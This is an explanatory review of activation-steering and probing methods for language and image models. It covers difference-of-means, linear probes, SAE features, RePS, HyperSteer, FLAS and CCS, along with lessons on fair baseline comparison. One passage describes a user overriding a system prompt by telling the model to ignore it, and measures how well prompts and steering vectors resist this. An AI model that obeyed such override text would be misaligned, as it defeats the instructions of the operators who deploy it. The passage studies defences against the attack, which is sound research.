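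Pahde and colleagues then used each direction to retrain the network to ignore the stamp. Difference-of-means cut the share of the network's decision that depended on the stamped area from 62% to 26%, while four kinds of linear classifier cut it only to 54–60%. In two other networks, no direction made much difference. They still recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present.

### How later layers use the activation

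A pattern describes how a concept appears in the data, not what happens when someone changes the data. Steering is like an experiment in which researchers control brain activity directly and study its effects on behaviour, and Haufe and colleagues point out that such experiments need a different model.

In the two-number example, the detector still gives the steered activation (1, −1) a score of 2, the same as a real positive example. If later layers also subtracted the second number from the first, adding the detector's weights would steer well. The table shows how much a push of length 1 would change the later layers' output, depending on which weighted sum they computed.

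| Weights that later layers apply | Push along difference-of-means | Push along the detector's weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −0.71 |

If later layers subtract the noise, the detector's direction steers better than difference-of-means. If they give the second number a large positive weight, the detector's direction steers the wrong way. Difference-of-means has the same effect in every row because it does not change the second number. The argument from filters and patterns therefore explains the probe's failure only if later layers do not cancel noise the way the probe does.

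### Evidence from language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B on truthfulness and sentiment. They used the penalised version of Fisher's formula and increased the penalty λ in steps, which moved the direction from one heavily corrected for covariance to the plain difference-of-means.

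A longer push has more effect in almost any direction, so the researchers compared directions at equal side effects. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in how strongly the model favoured a true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones.

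The best probes corrected for covariance and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for difference-of-means, but the best steering directions were closer to difference-of-means in all six combinations of model and concept. This also held in 59 of 60 cases in tests at ten depths in each model, though the cases are not independent because they share models and data.

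These results also help distinguish this explanation from estimation error. The researchers estimated the covariance matrix from fewer examples than dimensions, so a better estimate might change the directions somewhat. But the probes worked very well on new examples, so they had not simply fitted noise in the training data.

Sadeghi and Becker then tested a simple assumption about later layers, that only the part of a push along difference-of-means affects behaviour. If so, a probe direction with a cosine of 0.25 to difference-of-means, pushed 1.5 times as hard for the same side effect, should have about 38% (0.25 × 1.5) of difference-of-means' effect on behaviour. The table compares the predictions with the results for a direction at or near the best probe. For the last column, they made the texts used to compute the directions more like the steered prompts.

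| Concept and model | Predicted effect, relative to difference-of-means | Measured effect | Measured effect, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

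If later layers cancelled noise the way the probe does, the probe's direction should have steered better than difference-of-means. It did so in only one of the twelve measurements, for truthfulness in Gemma with matched texts. In that measurement, removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the effect of difference-of-means by about two thirds, so the probe's advantage was mostly due to difference-of-means steering weakly.

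The predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across all the directions tested. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both curves change smoothly with λ and tend to rise together. The values in the table are a stricter test of the assumption, which failed for Gemma, where the probe's direction did much better than predicted. The researchers attribute this to a large component of Gemma's difference-of-means direction that neither detects the concept nor steers the model.

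For sentiment, directions between the two extremes initially steered 27 to 56% better than difference-of-means. When the training texts matched the prompts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. So difference-of-means is not always the best direction, but some apparent improvements on it depend on a mismatch between the texts and the prompts.

The gap between probing and steering was also smaller for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a factual question correctly. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer more often when their wrong answers varied between attempts. The probe's direction raised that rate by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for difference-of-means, but the two were almost equal in Qwen and Gemma. None of these measurements involved judging free-form text, so they don't show that the same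 mechanism fully accounts for the AxBench scores.

### Why difference-of-means is the safe choice

Usually nobody knows what weights later layers apply. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI proved in 2023 that difference-of-means is the best direction in the worst case. The proof assumes that the model's own version of the concept equals β · x plus a constant, where x is the activation and β is a set of unknown weights. This sum must predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would, but the labels can contain mistakes, and the model's concept can differ from the researcher's.

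The first step shows that β must have a positive dot product with the difference-of-means, δ. If the dot product were zero or negative, the weighted sum would be no higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones. Replacing the sum with its overall average would then predict the labels at least as well, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, any β with a positive dot product with δ can beat a constant guess, given a suitable scale and constant. All four sets of weights in the earlier table therefore satisfy the assumption.

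Adding a vector u changes the model's weighted sum by β · u. If u lies along the difference of means, δ, the change is always positive. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some permitted β gives that component a large enough weight of the opposite sign to make the change negative. In the example, the weights (1, 2) do this to the detector's direction. Only difference-of-means avoids this risk, so it has the best worst case among vectors of the same length.

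The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, since β · δ can be positive and tiny. It also covers values of β that trained models may never use, so difference-of-means may be more conservative than necessary. If researchers knew β, the best push would be along β. Methods trained on the model's output can learn something about β, which may be one reason ReFT-r1 beats difference-of-means. The theorem applies only where later layers respond linearly, and it uses the true averages, whereas a real vector contains estimation error.

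### Erasing a concept

Belrose and colleagues had already found a similar result for LEACE, a method that removes a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. EleutherAI explains that, for a yes-or-no concept, neutralising the difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient. This is because, as the first step of the steering proof shows, a linear classifier can beat a constant guess only if its weights have a positive dot product with δ, and no weights do once the two groups have the same average.

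A later EleutherAI post gives a formula for erasure when the labels are available. When the two groups are equally common, the formula subtracts half of δ from each positive example and adds half of δ to each negative one. In the two-number example, half of δ is (1, 0). After this change, the detector (1, −1) gives every example a score of 1, so it no longer separates the groups.

Removing the detector's direction does not erase the concept. If we remove each activation's component along (1, −1), the positive examples become (4, 4), (−2, −2) and (1, 1), and the negatives stay at (3, 3), (−3, −3) and (0, 0). A new classifier that uses either coordinate still has an AUROC of 0.67. For text without labels, a filter can estimate how much of the concept is present, but the correction still has to lie along the difference-of-means direction.

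### SAE features that respond and features that produce

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already use separate directions for detection and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs*, compare these directions to Haufe and colleagues' filters and patterns. But SAE features steered badly in AxBench even when researchers chose the ones that detected the concept best, so separating the two directions isn't enough to ensure good steering.

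Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give one reason for this failure in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, where they distinguish input features, which mainly respond to a concept in the text the model has read, from output features, which make the model write about it. To tell them apart, they first apply the model's final output step to a feature's steering direction, which gives the 20 tokens the feature most directly promotes.

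The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers turn up the feature, run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list rises, with a small adjustment for its rank. Computing the output score takes one run of the model and no labelled examples.

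In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored high on both. One input feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Steering with an output feature for "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

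The "primary" feature shows a limit of the argument for patterns. Adding a pattern can reproduce the activation a model would have after reading about a concept, but a model doesn't necessarily repeat a word it has read. Difference-of-means could have the same problem if a researcher computes it from texts that mention a concept and then wants the model to mention it.

Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench's concepts. In Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average overall steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they compare their results with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140 rather than with their own unfiltered results.

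The filtered features also outscored AxBench's published results for difference-of-means at both layers. This comparison favours the SAE because the researchers dropped features with low output scores without finding replacements, so the SAE average covers only some of the concepts included in the difference-of-means average. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that its feature was dropped.

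Later work supports the general advice to choose features by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for steering it. Jørgensen and Hansen use the output score as one step in a method that steers much better than AxBench's original SAE features.

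## When do more elaborate methods win?

Some elaborate methods beat difference-of-means by a wide margin, and a few now match or beat prompting on AxBench. The strongest learn from the text the model should produce, often for thousands of concepts at once. Another successful approach removes unrelated variation that an average would keep. These methods usually need extra data or computation, and some of their advantages shrink when the test changes. The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is strongest when nobody has yet named the concept, because difference-of-means can't be used then.

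### The current leaderboard

Stanford NLP keeps public AxBench leaderboards for detection and for steering with a single direction. The detection leaderboard contains only the original methods, and difference-of-means still ranks first. The steering leaderboard has several newer entries. Its "win rate" column actually contains overall steering scores.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
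|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | not tested | 0.742 | 1.091 | not tested | 0.917 |
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.720 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| SAE features, filtered by output score | not tested | not tested | 0.546 | 0.470 | 0.508 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |

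HyperSteer ranks first on the leaderboard, but its average covers only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer leads by only about 0.01. It also trailed prompting on both models in SteerScope. Developers submit their own methods to the leaderboard, and two strong methods from May 2026, FLAS and PrOSV, are missing.

### Training one vector well

RePS, ReFT-r1, difference-of-means and the plain learned vector, which came last in AxBench, all steer by adding one direction at one layer. The large gaps between their scores must therefore come from how researchers find the direction.

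Like the plain learned vector, ReFT-r1 learns a direction that makes the example responses likely. During training, ReFT-r1's steering strength depends on how strongly the text activates that direction, whereas AxBench trained the plain learned vector with the strength fixed at 1.

That detail seems to have mattered a lot. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training a single vector. The table also includes the leaderboard's figures for the other methods.

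| How researchers found the vector | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on example responses, strength fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Trained on example responses, random strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Trained on example responses, strength learned too | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |

The later researchers also searched more widely for good training settings, so the treatment of strength may not explain the whole improvement. Bao and colleagues do give a reason why it should matter. Their optimiser changes the strength and each of the thousands of numbers in the direction by a similar amount at each step, so they scale the two differently. For an activation of 2,304 numbers (48 squared), they start the numbers in the direction at a size of roughly 1/48 and the strength at a multiple of 48. The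 strength also takes larger steps. This keeps the product of strength and direction large enough to affect the model without overwhelming it.

RePS changes the objective as well. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added at a random strength, they maximise the gap between two quantities:

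β × (average log-probability per token of the response with the concept) − (average log-probability per token of the ordinary response)

The factor β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model assigns low probability to the response with the concept. A second term does the reverse by removing the direction from the activations and rewarding the model for preferring the ordinary response.

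Over the four settings, RePS averages 0.720. Vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained on the example responses alone, also with random strengths, average 0.650. An earlier preference objective, BiPO, averages 0.192 and loses to difference-of-means in three of the four settings, so training can produce a worse vector than simple averaging. BiPO penalises responses that are unlikely under the original model. The researchers suspect this is why it does badly, since a good answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely without steering.

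RePS doesn't close the gap to prompting. Its single vector beat the prompt in only one of six settings. On Gemma-3-27B, the largest model tested, it scored 1.269, compared with 1.547 for the prompt.

### Fitted and averaged vectors in image models

The cleanest comparison of fitting with averaging comes from models that generate images and video. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models that other developers had improved by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded legible text, the right objects in the right arrangement, and images that people prefer.

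The researchers tried to reproduce each improvement by adding the same fixed vectors to the original model for every prompt. They computed one set of vectors by averaging the difference between the improved and original models' activations, and fitted another so that the steered model's output matched the improved model's output. The fitting did not use the reward. The table shows how much of the improvement each set recovered in six of the models.

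| What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Human preference, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Human preference, FLUX.1 (all weights tuned) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Human preference, video | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Visual puzzles, video | 60.8% | 89.8% |

Averaging failed in two ways. For human preference in Stable Diffusion, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised the gain from 0.952 to 1.231 reward points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. For legible text, the averaged direction was wrong. When Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged ones, the remainder still produced 96% of the gain.

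A LoRA with the same number of parameters, which can affect each input differently, showed no detectable advantage over the fixed vector on most of the models and did worse on one, so greater flexibility does not explain the difference. The LoRA did better when the task was to teach a model a face it had never seen. A fixed vector may be enough to bring out an existing ability but not to add a new one.

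These results may not carry over to language models. The researchers added many vectors throughout each network and had an improved model whose outputs they could copy, but someone steering towards a new concept usually has only some example texts.

### Learning from thousands of concepts

Difference-of-means computes each concept's vector from scratch. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) instead trained one network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the concept. They started from a copy of the language model with its last layers removed and trained it on about 16,000 concepts, with 72 examples each. The best version also takes the language model's activations on the user's prompt as input, so it can produce a different vector for each prompt.

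*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with FLAS, which trains a network on the same concepts to move each token's activation in three small steps, recalculating the direction before each one. The table compares the two methods at layer 20, on concepts from their training data and on new ones.

| Method | 2B, seen concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, seen concepts | 9B, new concepts |
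|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | not possible | 0.630 | not possible |
| Difference-of-means | 0.178 | not possible | 0.322 | not possible |

HyperSteer nearly ties with prompting only on concepts it was trained on. On new concepts, it scores about 0.15 lower than prompting on both models. It still steers towards new concepts better than ReFT-r1 does towards concepts from its own training.

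The version of HyperSteer that reads only the description produces one fixed vector per concept. On the small model, these vectors were no better than ReFT-r1's for seen concepts, so most of HyperSteer's advantage there came from adapting the vector to each prompt. Shared training adds the ability to handle a concept without examples of it.

That ability takes a lot of data. HyperSteer's score on new concepts rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training concepts doubled. FLAS overtook prompting on the small model somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. The best teams in M5 similarly trained across thousands of products, but this is only an analogy because it is less clear what the steering networks learn that applies to many concepts.

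FLAS has the best published AxBench scores of the methods covered here and uses the same strength for every concept. Its lead over prompting on new concepts is large on the small model but only 0.022 on the large one. In SteerScope, FLAS gained less than prompting on the large model.

AxBench's data could also favour trained methods, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example responses and judges the steered ones. A method trained to reproduce those responses might pick up a style that the judge scores highly, whereas prompted answers are in Gemma's own style.

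### Different pushes for different tokens

The A-PSR method, which did so well in SteerScope, came from a study of how prompts work. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, whereas a fixed steering vector changes every token's activations by the same amount.

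A-PSR therefore uses a small linear probe at each layer to set how strongly it steers each token, and it doesn't steer tokens with a negative probe score. Detection and steering then use separate directions, and the argument from filters and patterns is also a reason to separate them. Before training, Heyman and Vandeputte can also discard the responses in which the prompt failed, so the method might learn to steer more reliably than the prompt it copies.

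PrOSV, the method Bao and colleagues propose, limits the intervention much more crudely. It adds a trained vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt, and adds nothing to the response tokens. With a preference objective like that of RePS, it scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B against 0.698 for prompting, and 1.102 against 1.060 on Qwen2.5-32B. On Gemma-2-9B it scored below prompting, 0.905 against 1.075.

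PrOSV's gain over prompting on Qwen did not hold on longer inputs. AxBench's instructions average about 20 tokens or fewer, but on maths problems with prompts of around 1,000 tokens, PrOSV scored 1.08 and prompting scored 1.47. PrOSV also made the model worse at maths, though far less than adding a vector to every token did.

| Accuracy on maths problems | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
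| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| PrOSV | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Same objective, vector added to every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |

The last row shows that a method can score well on AxBench while badly damaging the model's other abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the vector added to every token scored 0.886, nearly three times the difference-of-means score, but it left the model almost unable to do arithmetic. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern across many more methods, and prompting did the least damage relative to its effect.

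Another drawback of the larger methods is how much compute they need. FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B, and HyperSteer has more than 26 times as many. *On representation steering*, a post on Stanford's computer science site, describes the methods released since AxBench as promising but not breakthroughs, and argues that researchers should also compare how much compute the methods use.

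### Confounds that averaging keeps

Difference-of-means keeps everything that differs on average between the two groups of texts. If most of the texts that express patience are about gardening, the vector will also push the model towards gardening. More texts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the push towards gardening.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues address this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), uses texts about other concepts to work out which variation is unrelated, and needs no gradient descent. It averages the activations for each concept, then takes the target concept's average minus the average of all these averages. This gives a displacement δ. For each concept, it also computes a matrix S that records how the activations spread around the common average. It then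 calculates:

A = S of the target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions along which the target's texts spread out most compared with the others. CCS keeps only the part of δ that lies along the first k of them.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for patience and one for gardening, and δ is (2, 2). The target's activations have a variance of 5 in each number and a covariance of 4. The other concepts' activations have a variance of 1 in patience, 16 in gardening because those texts cover many subjects, and no covariance. With r = 1, A has 4 and −11 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and its leading eigenvector is (4, 1). Projecting δ onto this direction gives about (2.35, 0.59), which removes most of the gardening component and keeps the patience component.

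CCS uses the covariance matrix without inverting it, so it avoids dividing by poorly estimated variances. That may be one reason it works where Fisher's direction steered badly.

To test the idea, the researchers built two training sets of equal size for each of ten AxBench concepts, one with a natural mix of topics and one confounded by drawing about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The skewed data cut the steering score by 46% without the projection, from 0.565 to 0.306, and by 12% with it. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, compared with 0.07 for CCS. Deleting the topic's direction by hand gave a score of 0.583 but requires knowing the topic. CCS doesn't require this and scored 0.543. A 90% skew is severe, so ordinary datasets may benefit less.

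The main comparison suggests that ordinary datasets do contain confounds. On 50 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, the scores were:

| Method | Overall steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.03 |
| CCS, fully tuned | 0.84 |
| CCS, default settings | 0.70 |
| PCA | 0.53 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.48 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.48 |
| RepE (LAT) | 0.44 |
| Angular Steering | 0.25 |
| SEA | 0.24 |

The default settings give the fairer comparison with difference-of-means, since k and r are chosen separately for each concept when CCS is fully tuned. CCS's lead of 0.22 is still large. Twenty-three human raters also ranked CCS first among five methods.

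Complexity alone did not help the other methods. Linear-AcT, which changes activations at several layers, only tied with difference-of-means. Angular Steering, which rotates activations, did much worse, as did SEA, which also uses covariance. CCS gains from extra information about other concepts. Five to ten other concepts provided most of the benefit, and using 50 was slightly worse than using 20.

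### Tasks that suit prompts less well

In all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested, prompting worked best on AxBench concepts, but CCS beat it on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions. On Gemma, even difference-of-means beat prompting on those three tasks, though on the other two models it did not do so on personality or emotion. Prompting lowered Gemma's score for truthful and informative answers from 79.5 to 71.9, while difference-of-means raised it to 84.8 and CCS to 92.2. The prompts were short instructions, and better ones might have closed some of the gap.

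The effect of a prompt can also weaken over a long conversation. In a 20-turn test on Qwen3-8B with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With CCS it fell from 93% to 80%, and with difference-of-means from 36% to 10%. The test used only five concepts, so the difference between CCS and the prompt is uncertain.

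A user can also override a system prompt by telling the model to ignore it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this attack while trying to stop models from following 20 simple rules, such as including a telephone number. On Gemma-3-27B, the better of two prompts scored 0.275 out of 2 for suppression, while a RePS vector scored 0.734. The prompts did worse on larger models, which were also better at following the user's instructions. Without the attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vectors did.

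### Better labels for SAE features

In *Steering LLMs*, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because its feature descriptions were often wrong. They relabelled features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, and checked how well that share predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the best matches, up to 50 per site.

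On several of the 11 sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they did not match prompting. The researchers tuned the procedure on seven of the sites and one of their two layers, and the results were similar on the held-out layer.

Besides improving the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the concepts, layers and SAEs. The concepts were tags such as "baseball", which are simpler than most of AxBench's descriptions, and prompting scored higher on them too. The layers were 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31, and the SAEs had larger dictionaries and fewer active features. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength for each feature using 20 instructions and cross-validation. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, though from only five instructions.

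The choice of features also mattered. When the researchers kept the original descriptions, the features their procedure chose still steered better than random ones. So the procedure finds features that are easier to steer with, as well as better descriptions of them.

The researchers did not train LoRA on the tags, so its score comes from AxBench's own concepts. They did not compute difference-of-means for the tags either, although the tagged posts would have made that easy. The study is good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAE features, but it doesn't show that these features beat a simple method given the same labels.

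A smaller result suggests that training matters more than sparse features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers text towards different levels of a scheme for classifying educational goals. On the "understand" level, difference-of-means scored 0.752 and optimised sparse features scored 0.950. The same kind of optimisation without sparse features scored 0.907, achieving about four fifths of that improvement.

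### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

All these comparisons start with a concept someone has already named. Difference-of-means needs texts with and without the concept, and a prompt needs a description of it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned something unexpected has neither. An SAE can still provide a list of features to look through, as it did when Google DeepMind's researchers noticed formatting differences in their data on harmful requests.

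AxBench itself depends on SAEs in this way, because all its concepts, including the 16,000 used to train HyperSteer and FLAS, came from SAE features. Supervised methods steered towards these concepts more effectively than SAEs did. But many of the concepts are ordinary topics that a person or a language model could have listed, so this dependence is weak evidence that SAEs reveal anything surprising.

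The list is also incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen note that an SAE is not guaranteed to find every feature, and Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed most of the features in synthetic data. Failing to find a feature for deception would therefore be weak evidence that a model doesn't represent deception. When an SAE suggests a new concept, researchers can collect examples of it and train a linear probe to check. The relevant simple baselines for finding new concepts are methods that also work without labels, such as PCA or grouping similar activations.

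## How should a new method be compared with a baseline?

Several of the earlier results depended on how researchers set up the comparison. SAE probes lost most of their advantage once the baseline could also read every token, and a single choice of layer may have hurt the performance of difference-of-means in SteerScope. When researchers in other parts of machine learning repeated published comparisons with equal tuning and separate test data, the apparent progress often shrank or vanished. These remedies would also work for probes and steering, and forecasting competitions may offer a way to enforce them.

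### Audits in other fields

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) collected error rates for ten randomly chosen classification datasets. For each dataset, Hand compared the best published method with Fisher's linear discriminant and with always guessing the most common class. The linear discriminant achieved 85 to 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing.

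That measure makes the simple method look too good when errors are rare. On one dataset, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the linear discriminant 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear discriminant achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing but made nearly six times as many errors. Hand argued that small differences often disappear in practice because the data change. In one example, a tree classifier initially beat a linear one at predicting which customers of a British bank would default on a loan, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to learn who had repaid, so it could not have started using either classifier until about the time the lead began to fade.

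Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that an overhyped method can still be important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances but doubted they were as large in practice as people often claimed.

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as films. Only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat these simple methods by 10 to 20%, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The researchers tuned the simple methods but kept the published settings of the neural ones. This imbalance probably mattered little, because the neural methods' inventors had reported those settings for the same datasets.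 An extended audit, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Researchers in this field had often reported more than twice the accuracy of a classic method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and tuning procedure, and found that accuracy had barely improved. On one dataset, the 2006 method's first match was correct more often than any other method's. On the other two, it was 3 to 4 percentage points behind the best.

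*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods for training image classifiers to work on new kinds of pictures, such as sketches when the training data contained only photographs, paintings and cartoons. The simplest method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), just minimises the error over all the training examples. None of the other eight beat it by more than one percentage point on average.

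The audits have had mixed effects. In 2020, the main conference on recommender systems introduced a track for reproducibility studies. According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), this work has improved transparency and documentation, but it still relies on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and ways of measuring success. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that researchers were still comparing new models with badly tuned baselines, and that some had weakened the baselines by limiting their size.

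### Unequal tuning

Even difference-of-means requires a researcher to choose a layer, a steering strength and the tokens whose activations to average. Steering in an early layer may change how the model processes the text more than what it writes, while steering in a late layer may leave too little processing to work the concept into a sensible answer. The steering must also be strong enough to have an effect without ruining the text.

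The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of method. *Sweep Less, Steer More* used difference-of-means to steer three models towards five behaviours in free-form answers. Averaging activations over every token of the example answers gave Llama 3.1 8B a hallucination score of 0.98 out of 1 at the best layer. Using only the last token of each answer gave 0.39 at the best layer, compared with 0.25 without steering. A new method could easily beat the last-token baseline but lose to the one that averages over every token.

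Results also depend on which tokens the researcher steers. On ten concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Bao and colleagues got their highest concept rating, 1.41, by adding a trained vector to the whole prompt, but the best overall score with whole-prompt steering was 0.71. Their PrOSV method, which steers only four prompt tokens, gave at best a concept rating of 1.14 and an overall score of 0.92.

Searching these settings takes a lot of computation, since trying five strengths at each of 22 layers means 110 steered runs for every behaviour and model. Researchers have more reason to do this for a method they invented than for a baseline. The statistician David Hand expected comparisons by a method's inventors to favour it for this reason. He quoted another statistician's "ping-pong theorem", which says that either of two teams can beat the other's best model once it knows the score to beat.

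*Sweep Less, Steer More* describes a search that takes less compute. It ranks the layers by d′, Braun's measure of separation along the steering direction, and then tries the five strengths at only the top one or three.

| Search | Steered runs | Share of the full search's gain, multiple choice | Share of the full search's gain, free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer by d′ | 5 | 83% | 33–89% |
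| Top three layers by d′ | 15 | 97% | 90–100% |
| All 22 layers | 110 | 100% | 100% |

These are medians over models and behaviours, and the ranges cover three choices of token. The shortcut can still make a baseline much weaker in individual cases. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, the top three layers gave Llama a hallucination score of 0.60, while the full search reached 0.97.

The usual remedy is to give every method the same number of trials. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method, and Musgrave and colleagues ran 50 rounds of an automated search. Prompting should get a similar number of trials, such as 20 different wordings. But a trial that requires training takes more computation than one that only computes an average, so researchers should also report the total computation for each method.

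It also helps to separate tuning done once from tuning repeated for each concept. Bao and colleagues learn the steering strength during training, so each new vector doesn't need its own search over strengths. Their method still needs a search over learning rates and starting values once for each layer of a model. That search is a small part of the work for someone who wants 500 vectors, but it may be most of the work for someone who wants one.

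### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally good variants of a method, and each measured score contains independent random error. On average, the highest score will be 1.87 standard errors above the true value.

| Equally good variants | How much better the best one looks, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

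For example, suppose every variant truly answers 80% of questions correctly and the test has 50 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. If the variants' errors were independent, the best of 20 would appear to answer about 91% correctly, an exaggeration of 10.6 points. In practice, variants tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the exaggeration falls to about 7.5 points.

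Researchers can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. On new questions, the chosen variant would again score 80% on average. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning studies did not use a separate set of data to choose a variant. Researchers often checked accuracy on the test set throughout training and reported the highest value. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the same mistake in the code for two of their seven recommendation methods.

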